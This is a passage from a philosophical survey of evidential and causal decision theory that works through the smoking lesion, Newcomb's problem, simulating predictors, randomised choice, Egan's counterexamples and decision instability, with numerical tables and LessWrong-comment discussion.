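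| What she knows, and how the lesion acts | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Difference | Difference in cancer risk | Advice of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire unknown, lesion acts through desire only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Abstain |
| Strong desire known, lesion acts through desire only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Smoke |
| Desire seems strong, but she misjudges it one time in ten | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.17 | Abstain |
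| Strong desire known, lesion also acts on choice | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Abstain |

The size of the residual depends partly on how strongly the lesion affects the choice. If, among people with a strong desire, 82 percent of those with the lesion and 78 percent of those without it smoked, the agent's choice would shift the lesion's probability by only 0.02, and EDT would again recommend smoking. The residual also depends on how much the agent has already learned from her desire. If 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of people without it have the strong desire, someone who feels it is 99 percent sure that she has the lesion. Even with the original smoking rates of 0.9 and 0.6, her choice then shifts that probability by only 0.03.

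Once the agent knows her desire, the lesion still links her choice to her risk of cancer, just as the disposition in Newcomb's problem links her choice to the contents of the box. The two problems now have the same structure, which may seem to imply that anyone who takes one box should also abstain from smoking.

This does follow for an evidentialist, if the stakes are high enough for the strength of the link. The 0.18 difference in cancer risk is equivalent to a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right about 59 percent of the time. It does not follow for a causalist, who accepts that the two problems have the same structure but takes both boxes and smokes. Nor does it follow for Yudkowsky and Soares, who take one box because the predictor has modelled the agent's decision procedure, and advise smoking because the lesion has not. They would change that advice if someone had predicted before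 the agent's birth whether she would smoke, and had given her the lesion if the prediction was yes. Knowing only that the lesion is correlated with smoking and cancer doesn't rule out this possibility, so people who disagree about the case may be imagining different mechanisms.

### Why people cut one link and not the other

Many people treat the two common causes differently. They suppose that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, her brain would have been different and so would the prediction, but that if a non-smoker had smoked, she still wouldn't have had the lesion. *Counterfactuals*, a discussion-forum post on the two problems, asks why. It makes the problems as alike as possible by assuming a perfect predictor and a lesion that always goes with smoking and cancer. In its version, the lesion lies outside the main part of the brain and affects it by releasing hormones.

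Part of the proposed answer is that some links are easier to break than others. We can imagine the hormones never reaching the brain, which contradicts the problem as stated but is physically possible. It is much harder to imagine a brain that settles on one act while the person does another, unless we add something new, such as a chip that makes the final decision. The rest of the answer concerns what we are willing to count as the same problem. If the predictor no longer predicts the choice, he has no role left in the story, but a lesion that no longer affects behaviour still causes cancer.

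This plausibly explains why people's intuitions differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is justified. A causalist breaks both links when she compares acts, however tight they are. The explanation also suggests that people should be less willing to break the link from the lesion the closer the lesion acts to the choice, because if it acted on the reasoning itself, there would be no hormones to intercept on their way to the brain.

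### A lesion that acts through the decision rule

The standard Newcomb problem seems to need a common cause of this kind. All the participants want money and know the same facts about the boxes, so differences in belief or desire cannot explain why some take one box and others take two. Neal concludes that they must differ in their decision rules, which they may follow unconsciously, or in how well they apply them. He then asks whether a lesion could also affect decision rules, by making people more likely to reason as causalists. If it could, an agent who knew her beliefs and desires perfectly might still learn about the lesion from her choice. Neal reports that Nozick discussed such a case in 1969 and seems to have found it as plausible as other medical examples. Eells and Ahmed both dismissed the possibility.

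Ahmed objects that in any realistic version of the case, people with the lesion smoke more even if they have never heard of it and have no idea that smoking is evidence of anything. These people would make the same choice whether they followed EDT or CDT, so a lesion that only changed which theory they followed would not affect whether they smoked. The lesion must therefore act in some other way, presumably through desire.

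Neal agrees that this is right for Ahmed's version, but describes another. In it, everyone once mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained, depending on how they reasoned about such correlations. Researchers later found that smokers really did get more cancer, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no effect. In interviews, smokers and abstainers showed no difference in what they believed or wanted. The only explanation left seems to be a lesion that affects both how people decide and whether they get cancer. Neal admits that this story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one.

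The advice in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* also depends on what earlier subjects knew. The essay discusses Newcomb's Soda, a related problem in which a drink influences which ice cream people choose and determines whether they win a prize. It recommends chocolate, the flavour that indicates the prize, unless the agent knows of the link between soda and ice cream and the earlier subjects did not. Statistics about people who chose without knowing of a link may be weak evidence about someone who reasons from it.

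Eells raised a different objection, arguing that the common cause cannot affect which decision rule a rational agent uses, only the beliefs and desires to which she applies it. Neal replies that this requires everyone involved to have correctly worked out which decision theory is right. The debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people get this wrong for decades, whichever side is mistaken. If the participants were all perfectly rational, they would also all make the same choice, and the predictor would have no differences to detect.

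Neal's reply to Eells seems right, but the agent must also be unsure how she will decide. If she is certain that she follows EDT, and certain what it recommends, she already knows what she will do and cannot learn anything by doing it. Her choice gives her evidence only if, until she decides, she thinks her reasoning could lead her to either option. Ahmed makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners deliberate by the same chancy mechanism, neither can know what it will lead her to do until she has decided, so her decision is evidence about the other's. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows this for prisoners and not for smokers. Ahmed can answer that both prisoners know what problem they face, whereas his smokers may not. But that answer doesn't work against Neal's story, in which everyone knows what problem they face.

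In Neal's version, EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but he thinks the agent should smoke, as in the usual case. He also asks whether she should pay a small sum to find out if she has the lesion, assuming the knowledge has no value in itself. Under CDT she should not, because she will smoke whatever the result. Neal thinks that under EDT she should pay and then smoke either way, which he finds clearly irrational. Ahmed has a general reply to such arguments. Her act is a symptom of the lesion before the test but not after it, so she faces two different problems and can consistently act differently in them.

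Whether EDT recommends paying depends on the numbers. For the earlier agent, who has a strong desire and a lesion that also acts on her choice, abstaining without a test is worth −5.69. If taking the test is not itself evidence about the lesion, her probability of having the lesion stays at 0.9 on average, so taking a free test and then smoking is worth −6.25. EDT would therefore recommend refusing even a free test. That is almost as awkward for EDT, because she would be avoiding free information to keep her abstinence a good sign.

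### Private knowledge in Newcomb's problem

Neal makes the survival of the link part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. It is not enough that the predictor has the same accuracy R for both acts. Nothing the participant knows may change her own probability that the prediction is correct, given either act. If B is everything she knows, then

P(correct | one box, B) = P(correct | both boxes, B) = R.

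Given what the agent knows about herself, one-boxing is then just as strong evidence of a full box as it is in the population. On this definition, a participant who can already tell from her feelings or background what the predictor expects is not facing Newcomb's problem.

To find out whether ordinary people could satisfy the condition, Neal describes a predictor who sorts them into categories by such things as education, height and brain volume, and has estimated how many people in each category take one box. If he predicted the majority choice in each category, he would usually be more accurate about one act than the other, so he makes some predictions at random. In one example, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 percent do. Predicting the majority choice is right for 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent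 of two-boxers. If he instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14 percent of the larger one, he is right for 77 percent of each group.

The link can fail when a participant knows too much about herself. Neal takes an example from Viger and colleagues, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her category then screens off her choice from the prediction, as the desire screens off smoking from the lesion in the tickle defence, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

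If she does not know her category, her believed accuracy is exactly R, even if she knows everything else about the method. If she knows her category but has no idea how people in it choose, her own choice is evidence about them, and so about what the predictor expects of her. Neal calculates her believed accuracy for R = 0.7 when there are two categories and she initially thinks every proportion of one-boxers in each is equally likely. If the categories are the same size, it is 0.70. If they contain 60 and 40 percent of the population, it is 0.73 for someone in the larger and 0.66 for someone in the smaller.

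She will also know things about herself that the predictor does not. Neal's examples are having read Nozick's paper and getting a headache from deliberating. He models this by adding two private categories to the predictor's two, and again assumes she starts with no idea how people in each combination choose. In the table, the predictor's categories are equal in size and R is 0.7.

| Sizes of the private categories | Believed accuracy in the first | Believed accuracy in the second |
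|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.73 | 0.56 |

In the last row, some runs of the calculation give 0.735 for the larger category before rounding, so believed accuracy ranges from about 0.56 to 0.74. The predictor's statistics mostly reflect the larger private category, so someone in the smaller one has less reason to think they apply to her. If she has no evidence about which private category is larger, her believed accuracy returns to 0.70.

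At the usual stakes, these departures from R do not change EDT's advice, because even a believed accuracy of 0.56 is far above the threshold of 0.5005. They would change it if the transparent box held 200,000 dollars, which would raise the threshold to 0.6. Under EDT, members of the larger private category should then take one box and members of the smaller one should take both, even though the predictor predicts 70 percent of people correctly overall.

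The participant's confidence in the prediction can fall much further when she has definite opinions about how people like her choose. In one of Neal's examples, with unequal categories and lopsided initial beliefs, a two-boxer in the smaller category gives the prediction only a 0.29 chance of being correct. Neal also concedes that real people know far more about themselves than any such model includes. A participant who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping his categories secret, or by making them so narrow that traits she considers unusual are common among the people he compares her with.

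One psychological experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether participants think the link survives what they know about themselves. Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92 percent of previous one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17 percent of two-boxers. No such program existed, and the stakes were only about a dollar. Sixty-five percent of participants took one box. Ahmed suggests that they may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, taking both boxes would have been the right choice under EDT, because they could feel those inclinations themselves. Neal sees little reason to think they understood the program this way.

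## Whether a certain connection changes the graph

A realistic predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and not everyone with a realistic lesion smokes. Some people think the problems change in kind without these exceptions. If the predictor cannot be wrong, they see no reason to draw the act and the prediction as separate variables, and they conclude that even a causalist should take one box.

In the LessWrong comments on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, one commenter claimed that smoking has the same structure as Newcomb's problem if the gene affects the choice itself, and not just the desire. Another replied that the strength of the connection makes a big difference, and asked why anyone would draw the gene and the choice as two nodes if the gene makes it certain that someone will smoke.

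This second commenter treats Newcomb's problem the same way. The predictor, Omega, is perfect, and its prediction determines whether the opaque box is full. If the prediction depends on some third thing, then either that thing is really the choice itself or the agent could exploit it to fool Omega, which would make this a different problem. So the decision and the prediction are one node, with an arrow to the money. Choosing one box then leads to a million and choosing two leads to a thousand, so CDT recommends one box.

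The first commenter, the critic of merging, answers that Omega must examine some property of the agent's earlier state, and that the arrow to the money starts there. In the critic's clearest example, the universe is deterministic, and Omega recorded the state of every atom a million years ago and calculated what the agent would do. That state led to the prediction and the decision by separate routes, and no arrow joins the decision to the prediction.

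### Variables that always match

The gene and smoking can be merged only if they match in every case, which requires that every carrier smokes and that nobody without the gene does. The arrow between them then has a strength of exactly 1. The first condition alone is not enough. In the earlier population where one person in a hundred had the gene, only about 9 percent of smokers would carry it even if every carrier smoked.

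Even if the connection between the prediction and the choice is certain, they may still be two variables. Two clocks set by the same radio signal always agree, but turning the hands of one does not move the hands of the other. Similarly, if someone changed Omega's prediction before Omega filled the box, the contents would change but the agent's choice would not.

The commenters discuss a case in which someone called Mentok interferes with the act instead. Omega identifies the agent as a one-boxer and fills the box, and then Mentok takes control of her and forces her to take both boxes. The critic says the million is still there if Omega could not foresee Mentok. If Omega could foresee him, the earlier state behind the prediction includes Mentok as well as the agent.

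If Omega misses Mentok, Omega is not a perfect predictor, so the story contradicts the problem. But every intervention contradicts some regularity in the original problem. Setting the act from outside overrides the probability of the act given the disposition, whether that probability was 0.9 or 1. We imagine the change to find out which parts of the system depend on which. We cannot learn this from a perfect record, because all three graphs below are compatible with it.

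| Graph | If someone forces the act after Omega fills the box | If someone alters the prediction before Omega fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition causes both act and prediction | Contents stay the same | Contents change, act stays the same |
| Act causes the earlier prediction | Contents match the forced act | Contents change, act stays the same |
| Act and prediction are one node | Contents match the forced act | Contents and act both change |

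In the usual story, the answers are those in the first row. Certainty may still mean, as Stern argued, that the agent's own choice is not an intervention. That would be a fact about what she can do, and it would not show that her act and the prediction are the same thing.

### Arrows that run backwards in time

The commenter who favours merging also denies that causes must come before their effects. To an Omega who can work out all of history, time is just another direction. A world where the agent takes one box differs physically from a world where she takes two, and in a deterministic universe that difference extends into the past as well as the future. So if we change her act, the prediction changes too.

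The critic accepts that CDT would recommend one box if "cause" meant this, but doubts that the founders of CDT meant it. On the critic's usage, an act and the laws of nature can together imply earlier events that the act does not cause. The critic seems right. On the broader usage, the agent's choice would also cause the arrangement of atoms a million years ago, and if all and only carriers of the gene smoked, a smoker would cause her own gene. Causation would then no longer distinguish the effects of smoking from what smoking merely indicates, which is the distinction CDT was meant to capture. The broader usage amounts to reading the counterfactuals as Horgan did, letting the past vary with the act.

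Real backward causation would change the graph by adding an arrow from the act to the prediction. Causal graphs cannot contain loops, but their arrows need not follow the order of time. If the predictor were right with probability R because of this arrow, the causal dependence of a full box on one-boxing would be 2R − 1, and CDT would recommend one box whenever R exceeded 0.5005.

Nozick excluded backward causation, and so does Neal, who requires the predictor to be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. Neal cites two philosophers who were more tempted by the idea. McKay (2004) wondered whether an agent facing a perfect predictor might have reason to believe that she influences the past, but decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead. Schmidt (1998) argued that a highly accurate predictor is best understood as a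 case of backward causation, although Neal thinks Schmidt's own scenario involves none in the ordinary sense. Spohn's arrow from act to prediction does not imply backward causation, because it represents a common cause that he has removed from the graph.

A backward arrow also requires the agent not to respond to the prediction. If she sees it and responds, there is also an arrow from prediction to act, and the graph has a loop. Neal describes the trouble this causes when both boxes are transparent. If a participant takes one box when the million is missing and both when it is there, no prediction about her can be correct. If she takes one box when the million is there and both when it is missing, either prediction will be correct. So whether a predictor can be infallible depends partly on how the agent would respond to what she sees.

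### Combinations that never occur

When a gene and smoking match perfectly, some combinations have no cases. Nobody smokes without the gene, and nobody with the gene abstains. This creates a problem for anyone trying to estimate the effect of smoking from data. If we allow that smoking might affect cancer directly, the risk under an intervention is

P(C | do(A)) = P(G) × P(C | G, A) + P(not-G) × P(C | not-G, A).

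The last factor is the cancer rate among smokers who lack the gene. Every smoker has the gene, so calculating this rate means dividing zero by zero.

Suppose half the population has the gene, and cancer rates are 0.5 among smokers and 0.1 among abstainers. If the gene causes the extra cancer, making everyone smoke would leave the overall risk at 0.30. If smoking causes it and the gene only makes people smoke, the risk would rise to 0.50. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, but a few smokers without the gene would distinguish them. If one non-carrier in a thousand smoked, a population of a million would include 500 such smokers. About 50 of them would get cancer if the gene causes the extra cancer, and about 250 if smoking does.

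Commenters on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* suggest testing whether smoking causes cancer by randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain, or by checking whether cancer rates follow changes in tobacco taxes. The tax method would fail if genes completely determined who smokes, because a tax could not change anyone's habits. Random assignment would work only if researchers could override the gene, and the connection between the gene and smoking would then no longer be certain among the people in the trial.

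Newcomb's problem has the same gap in its data. If the predictor has never been wrong, nobody has ever taken both boxes and found the million. The payoff table still lists 1,001,000 dollars for that combination, because we know that a full box would contain a million dollars whether the player took one box or both. In the smoking lesion, the stipulation that the gene causes the cancer likewise tells us what would happen in combinations nobody has observed.

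A one-boxer may want to delete the combinations of act and box contents that never occur. Only two outcomes then remain, a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both, so the dominance argument can't compare the acts with the contents held fixed. The causalist keeps all four combinations because she wants to know what each act would get her given what is already in the box. If her prior probability of a full box is 0.5, she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. She uses these values to compare the acts, not to predict her winnings, since she is certain to leave with exactly a million or exactly a thousand.

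CDT gives weight to an outcome that the agent knows she will never receive, which is strange. Someone who accepts this objection to how CDT evaluates acts has a reason to prefer another theory, but the objection doesn't support merging the nodes and then applying CDT as before.

### The jump at certainty

Merging the nodes at certainty also makes CDT's advice change abruptly. If the predictor relies on the agent's disposition and is wrong once in a million cases, the act and prediction clearly must be separate nodes, and two-boxing is better by K ($1,000). If the predictor is never wrong and we merge the nodes, one-boxing is better by M − K ($999,000). The table gives the advantage of one-boxing in dollars, so a negative number favours two-boxing.

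| R | Common cause | Backward arrow | Common cause, merged only at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1,000 | 799,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.99 | −1,000 | 979,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.999999 | −1,000 | 998,998 | −1,000 |
| 1 | −1,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The values in the two columns that keep the same graph throughout do not jump at R = 1. In the last column, removing a single error in a million is worth a million dollars because the graph changes. Someone who thinks a perfect predictor must work by backward causation could defend this change, but backward causation that occasionally failed would also justify one-boxing. The justification would then come from the mechanism and would not require R = 1.

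The jump also makes the choice depend on something the agent can hardly know. Let u be her credence that the predictor is strictly perfect, and suppose she merges the nodes only in that case. One-boxing is then better when

u × 999,000 > (1 − u) × 1,000,

which means u > 0.001. No track record can tell her that the error rate is exactly zero. A predictor who is wrong once in 10,000 cases still has about a 90 percent chance of getting 1,000 cases in a row right. Neal leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis partly for this reason. He does not see how such a predictor could exist in the real world, or how a participant could be absolutely certain that she faced one. He also cites a report by Wolpert and Benford that Newcomb himself did not insist on perfection.

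This continuity argument works against someone who takes two boxes at 99.9999 percent and one box at 100 percent solely because the number has reached 100 percent. It does not establish which choice to revise. Someone who is sure about two-boxing at 99.9999 percent can extend that answer to certainty, while someone who is sure about one-boxing at certainty can extend that answer downwards. The one-boxer then needs a reason other than causal dependence, because the common-cause graph contains no such dependence below certainty.

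Consistent evidentialists don't need to revise their view, because the value they assign to one-boxing rises smoothly with R, and neither do causalists who take two boxes at every accuracy. The commenter who favours merging might accept the jump, having already said that a problem with an Omega who can be fooled is not really Newcomb's problem. But if only R = 1 counts as Newcomb's problem, much of the literature is about a different problem, since Neal lists several authors who set the accuracy at 90 or 95 percent.

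### A predictor who simulates the agent

Neal offers a causalist a better reason to one-box against very accurate predictors. He argues that a predictor can be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. Nobody can do this now, and he allows that it may never be possible. If a *functionalist* view of consciousness is right, having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the real participant's. Someone deciding between one box and two therefore could not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. Neal concludes that both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box.

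His argument keeps act and prediction separate and needs no backward arrow. The graph contains two acts at different times:

simulated act → prediction → contents of the opaque box

real act → payoff

with a further arrow from the contents to the payoff. If the agent is the simulation, her choice comes before the prediction and causes it in the ordinary way.

A small calculation illustrates how CDT can then favour one box. Let c be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, choosing one box puts a million dollars in the opaque box. If she is real, choosing one box costs a thousand. One-boxing is therefore better when

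c × M > (1 − c) × K,

which holds whenever c is greater than 1/1001. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by 499,500 dollars.

The threshold is so low that she need not be confident of functionalism. A small credence that simulations are conscious could be enough, provided her resulting credence that she is a simulation meets the threshold. But if she is certain that no simulation could be conscious, she can infer from her own experience that she is real, and she should take both boxes.

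The calculation also depends on her concern for the real participant, because a simulation receives no money. An agent who cares only about what she herself will collect, and who does not count the real participant's winnings as hers, gains nothing from one-boxing if she is simulated and loses a thousand if she is real. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem excludes concern for what *other* participants receive, so it matters whether the real participant counts as someone else. Neal also specifies that the agent deliberates after the predictor has filled the boxes, but the simulation deliberates before then. He acknowledges that people may think the scenario breaks the rules, and gives his verdict for those who accept it.

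The critic on LessWrong assumed that Omega would predict by running a simulation, but drew only the arrows from the earlier state of the atoms. If the simulation contains a conscious agent making a choice, that graph leaves out a cause of the prediction. The extra arrow gives a causalist a reason to one-box even if the simulation is imperfect. R does not appear in the calculation above because the simulated choice fixes the prediction even if the real participant later chooses differently. Functional decision theory also recommends one box here, but it does not require the agent to suspect that she is the simulation.

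### Several simulations and random choice

An agent who chooses at random might defeat even a very good predictor. One commenter imagines someone who measures a quantum particle and takes one box or two depending on the result. If Omega predicts by deterministic calculation, it could not be certain of predicting this person's choice correctly. The critic replies that either quantum mechanics is false in the story or Omega makes the offer only to people whose choices will not depend on quantum effects.

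Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the participant randomises. Neal finds this as unmotivated as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. He shows that randomising can break the link between act and prediction. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80 percent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full. The result of her random choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, so the residual dependence is zero.

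In a variant that Neal takes from Aaronson, the predictor foresees the probability that the participant will take one box and fills the opaque box with that same probability. EDT then recommends taking one box with certainty and CDT recommends taking both with certainty, so they still conflict. The predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half, if the participant decides by tossing a fair coin.

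Neal shows that a participant may do best by choosing at random when the predictor runs several simulations that are not fully reliable. For example, each simulation might reproduce her reasoning but not the outcome of her random choice, and the predictor might go by the majority of an odd number of simulations. A small chance of taking both boxes will then rarely change the majority, but it will sometimes earn the real participant an extra thousand dollars.

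A causalist can reach the same result by asking what her own choice would change. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the n simulations or the real participant. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the others split evenly. Let d be the probability that they do. One-boxing is then better when

n × d × M > K.

Suppose there are three simulations. If she is sure that all her counterparts will take one box, d is zero, and she should take both boxes. But they reason as she does, so they would take both too. If each takes both with probability t, independently of the others, d is 2t(1 − t), and she is indifferent between taking one box and taking both when 6t(1 − t) = K/M. The smaller solution for t is about 1 in 6,000, which also gives the real participant the highest average winnings.

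The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of simulations, with the usual amounts in the boxes.

| Number of simulations | Best probability of taking both boxes | Chance that the opaque box is empty | Average winnings in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.017% | 1 in 12 million | 1,000,000.08 |
| 11 | 5.4% | 1 in 106,000 | 1,000,045 |
| 101 | 29.7% | 1 in 104,000 | 1,000,287 |

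The gains over always taking one box are tiny, and an agent following CDT may miss them. If she expects all her counterparts to take both boxes, d is again 0 and she has no causal reason to do otherwise. The real participant then gets only a thousand dollars. Neal notes that with a simulating predictor, the choice an agent is considering can affect her probabilities for what the predictor expects, though he considers this difficulty less serious here than in some related problems.

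With 101 simulations and the best mixture, the predictor would almost always expect one-boxing and would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. To do better, he would have to simulate the random process too. Neal suggests that a sufficiently detailed simulation might include the coin the participant tosses. It might also let the predictor foresee her attempts to randomise in her head, such as taking one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number.

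## When the effect of the act depends on the hidden cause

A causalist in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to know how likely the opaque box is to be full, because taking both boxes is better by K whether it is full or empty. In the ordinary smoking lesion, she likewise doesn't need to know how common the gene is. But if the hidden cause changes what her act would do, no act is best in every state, so she needs a probability for the hidden cause. It then also matters whether she uses the probability she had before considering her act or the one she would have on learning that she had done it.

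### Egan's counterexamples

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) presents several problems of this kind. Egan had accepted CDT because he thought EDT gave irrational advice in the smoking lesion, but he came to think that CDT gives irrational advice in other cases. He says he has no other theory to offer.

In the *Murder Lesion*, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She has practised and her gun is reliable, so she thinks that if she shot she would probably hit him. But a certain brain lesion makes people both more likely to attempt murder and more likely to miss, and most people who shoot have it. Egan assigns a value of 10 to a hit, −10 to a miss and 0 to not shooting. For the probabilities, he specifies only that Mary's probability that she would hit if she shot is above one half, and that it falls below one half conditional on her shooting.

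Suppose these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. CDT values shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and recommends it. EDT values it at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 and recommends refraining. Egan thinks shooting is irrational, because Mary would be choosing the act she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

In the *Psychopath Button*, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he initially thinks he is probably not a psychopath, CDT recommends pressing it, even though pressing it would be strong evidence that it will kill him. Egan reports that some people do not share his intuition about Mary, but that nearly everyone shares his intuition about Paul.

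Egan adds a case in which an oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite the agent. He thinks she should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison her neighbours' dogs in the hope of avoiding the bite. The oracle need not be infallible, but the more reliable the agent thinks it is, the worse an idea it is to try to prevent what it predicts. So the strength of the evidence matters for Egan here, even though he thinks it should not stop anyone from smoking in the ordinary smoking lesion.

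### A rare gene that makes smoking dangerous

The LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* describes a smoking case from Egan's paper and a recipe for making similar cases. The recipe starts from a counterexample to EDT in which a gene causes both an act and a bad outcome. It then changes the gene so that it makes the act cause the bad outcome, rather than causing that outcome by itself. In the smoking version, a rare gene makes people smoke and also makes smokers vulnerable to cancer. Susan would mildly prefer to smoke.

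Suppose one person in a hundred has the gene, smokers with the gene always get cancer, and nobody else does. Let the loss from cancer be 100 and the pleasure of smoking 5.

| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −95 | 5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Smoking is better without the gene and much worse with it, so there is no dominance argument for either act. Abstainers never get cancer, so the causal dependence of cancer on smoking is P(G), the base rate of the gene, while the evidential dependence is P(G | A), the gene rate among smokers. Causal decision theory recommends smoking if P(G) is below 5/100 = 0.05, and evidential decision theory applies the same threshold to P(G | A).

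CDT uses the gene's unconditional probability, 0.01, and values smoking at 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4, so it recommends that Susan smoke. EDT's recommendation depends on how people with and without the gene behave. Suppose, as in the first section, that 90 percent of people with the gene smoke and 10 percent of the others do. The gene's probability given smoking is then about 0.083, so EDT values smoking at about 5 − 8.3 = −3.3 and recommends abstaining. If half of the non-carriers smoke instead, the smokers in every 1,000 people are 9 carriers and 495 non-carriers. The probability falls to 9/504, or about 0.018, so EDT values smoking at about 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 and, like CDT, recommends it.

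| | Strong arrow | Weak arrow |
|---|---|---|
| P(smoke), with and without the gene | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| Strength of arrow from gene to smoking | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P(gene) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P(gene) given smoking | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| Value of smoking under CDT | 4 | 4 |
| Value of smoking under EDT | −3.3 | 3.2 |

The columns differ only in how often people without the gene smoke. With the other numbers fixed, the theories disagree when fewer than about 17 percent of non-carriers smoke.

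However, EDT's recommendation depends on the ratio of the two smoking rates, not on the difference between them, which is how arrow strength is measured here. EDT recommends abstaining only when the ratio exceeds about 5.2. If 6 percent of carriers and 1 percent of non-carriers smoke, the arrow has a strength of only 0.05, but the ratio is 6. The gene's probability given smoking is then 0.057, and EDT recommends abstaining. An arrow of strength 0.4 can still leave the theories in agreement if the ratio is below the threshold.

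The gene must also be rare for CDT and EDT to disagree. One commenter objected that CDT would advise against smoking anyway, since Susan might have the gene and smoking would then give her cancer. The post's author replied that the gene is meant to be so rare that the pleasure of smoking outweighs this risk. If the gene's frequency is above 5 percent, CDT recommends abstaining, and so does EDT, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. The theories disagree when the frequency is between about 0.6 and 5 percent with the smoking rates in the strong-arrow column, and between about 2.8 and 5 percent with those in the weak-arrow column.

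### Updating on one's own inclination

Defenders of CDT usually argue that Susan's probability for the gene should not stay at 0.01 while she decides. If she notices that she is inclined to smoke, this is already evidence that she has the gene, and she should use it when she applies CDT.

Philosophers call a decision *unstable* when leaning towards either act gives the agent a reason to prefer the other. The standard example is Allan Gibbard and William Harper's story of Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death used very reliable predictions to fill in an appointment book, and he will look in the city it names. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. As he becomes more confident that he will ride to Aleppo, he has more reason to think the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks safer. But once he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.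 Newcomb's problem isn't unstable. As an agent becomes confident that she will take both boxes, she also becomes confident that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still looks better by K.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, applies this to Mary. Given her initial beliefs, CDT recommends shooting. Once she leans towards shooting, she should think she probably has the lesion, and CDT then recommends refraining. Armendt argues that Egan takes advice that was right for Mary's earlier beliefs and treats it as CDT's advice after her beliefs have changed.

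For Susan, let x be her probability that she will smoke, and assume that each act remains as strong a sign of the gene as it is in the population. Her probability of having the gene is then

P(G) = x × P(G | A) + (1 − x) × P(G | not-A).

With the strong arrow, her probability of having the gene is 0.083x + 0.001(1 − x), where x is her confidence that she will smoke. This probability equals 0.01 when x is 0.108, the proportion of people who smoke. It reaches the threshold of 0.05 when x is about 0.59, and above that CDT recommends abstaining. With the weak arrow, the probability is only 0.018 even if she is certain that she will smoke, so CDT always recommends smoking.

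| Susan's probability that she will smoke | Value of smoking under CDT, strong arrow | Value of smoking under CDT, weak arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 59% | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | −2.5 | 3.4 |

The strength of the arrow into the act can therefore matter to a causalist. It affects what Susan learns about herself while deciding, and so whether her decision is stable, though it doesn't change the effect smoking has on her.

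Suppose she becomes more inclined to smoke whenever smoking looks better than what she currently expects to get, and less inclined whenever it looks worse. Brian Skyrms calls rules like this "seeking the good". In the strong-arrow case, if her inclination changes gradually, it settles at 59 percent, where the two acts look equally good. If it changes in large jumps, it may swing back and forth, though it will still settle if the jumps shrink in a suitable way.

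Causalists disagree about whether Susan has to reach this point. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He considers instability a real problem for CDT and develops a "deliberational" theory to avoid it. According to Armendt, this theory requires a rational agent to be at the balance point already, and treats her beliefs there as a mixed act. For Susan, that means smoking with a probability of 0.59. James Joyce argues instead that she must use all the free information she can get before she acts. Her deliberation keeps supplying such information until the acts are tied, so she should continue to that point and then pick either one.

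Armendt thinks that neither requirement belongs to CDT. On his view, the theory gives correct advice at every stage, as long as the agent uses the beliefs she has at that stage. If further deliberation isn't worthwhile, Susan may stop while smoking still looks better, and smoke. He also recommends that anyone who recognises an unstable problem just pick an act as a shortcut, because the exact balance point is hard to find when the payoffs and probabilities are not symmetrical. Schwarz mentions a different possibility, that the agent ought to end up undecided. Decision theory would then primarily recommend a state of decision or indecision, and only secondarily an act.

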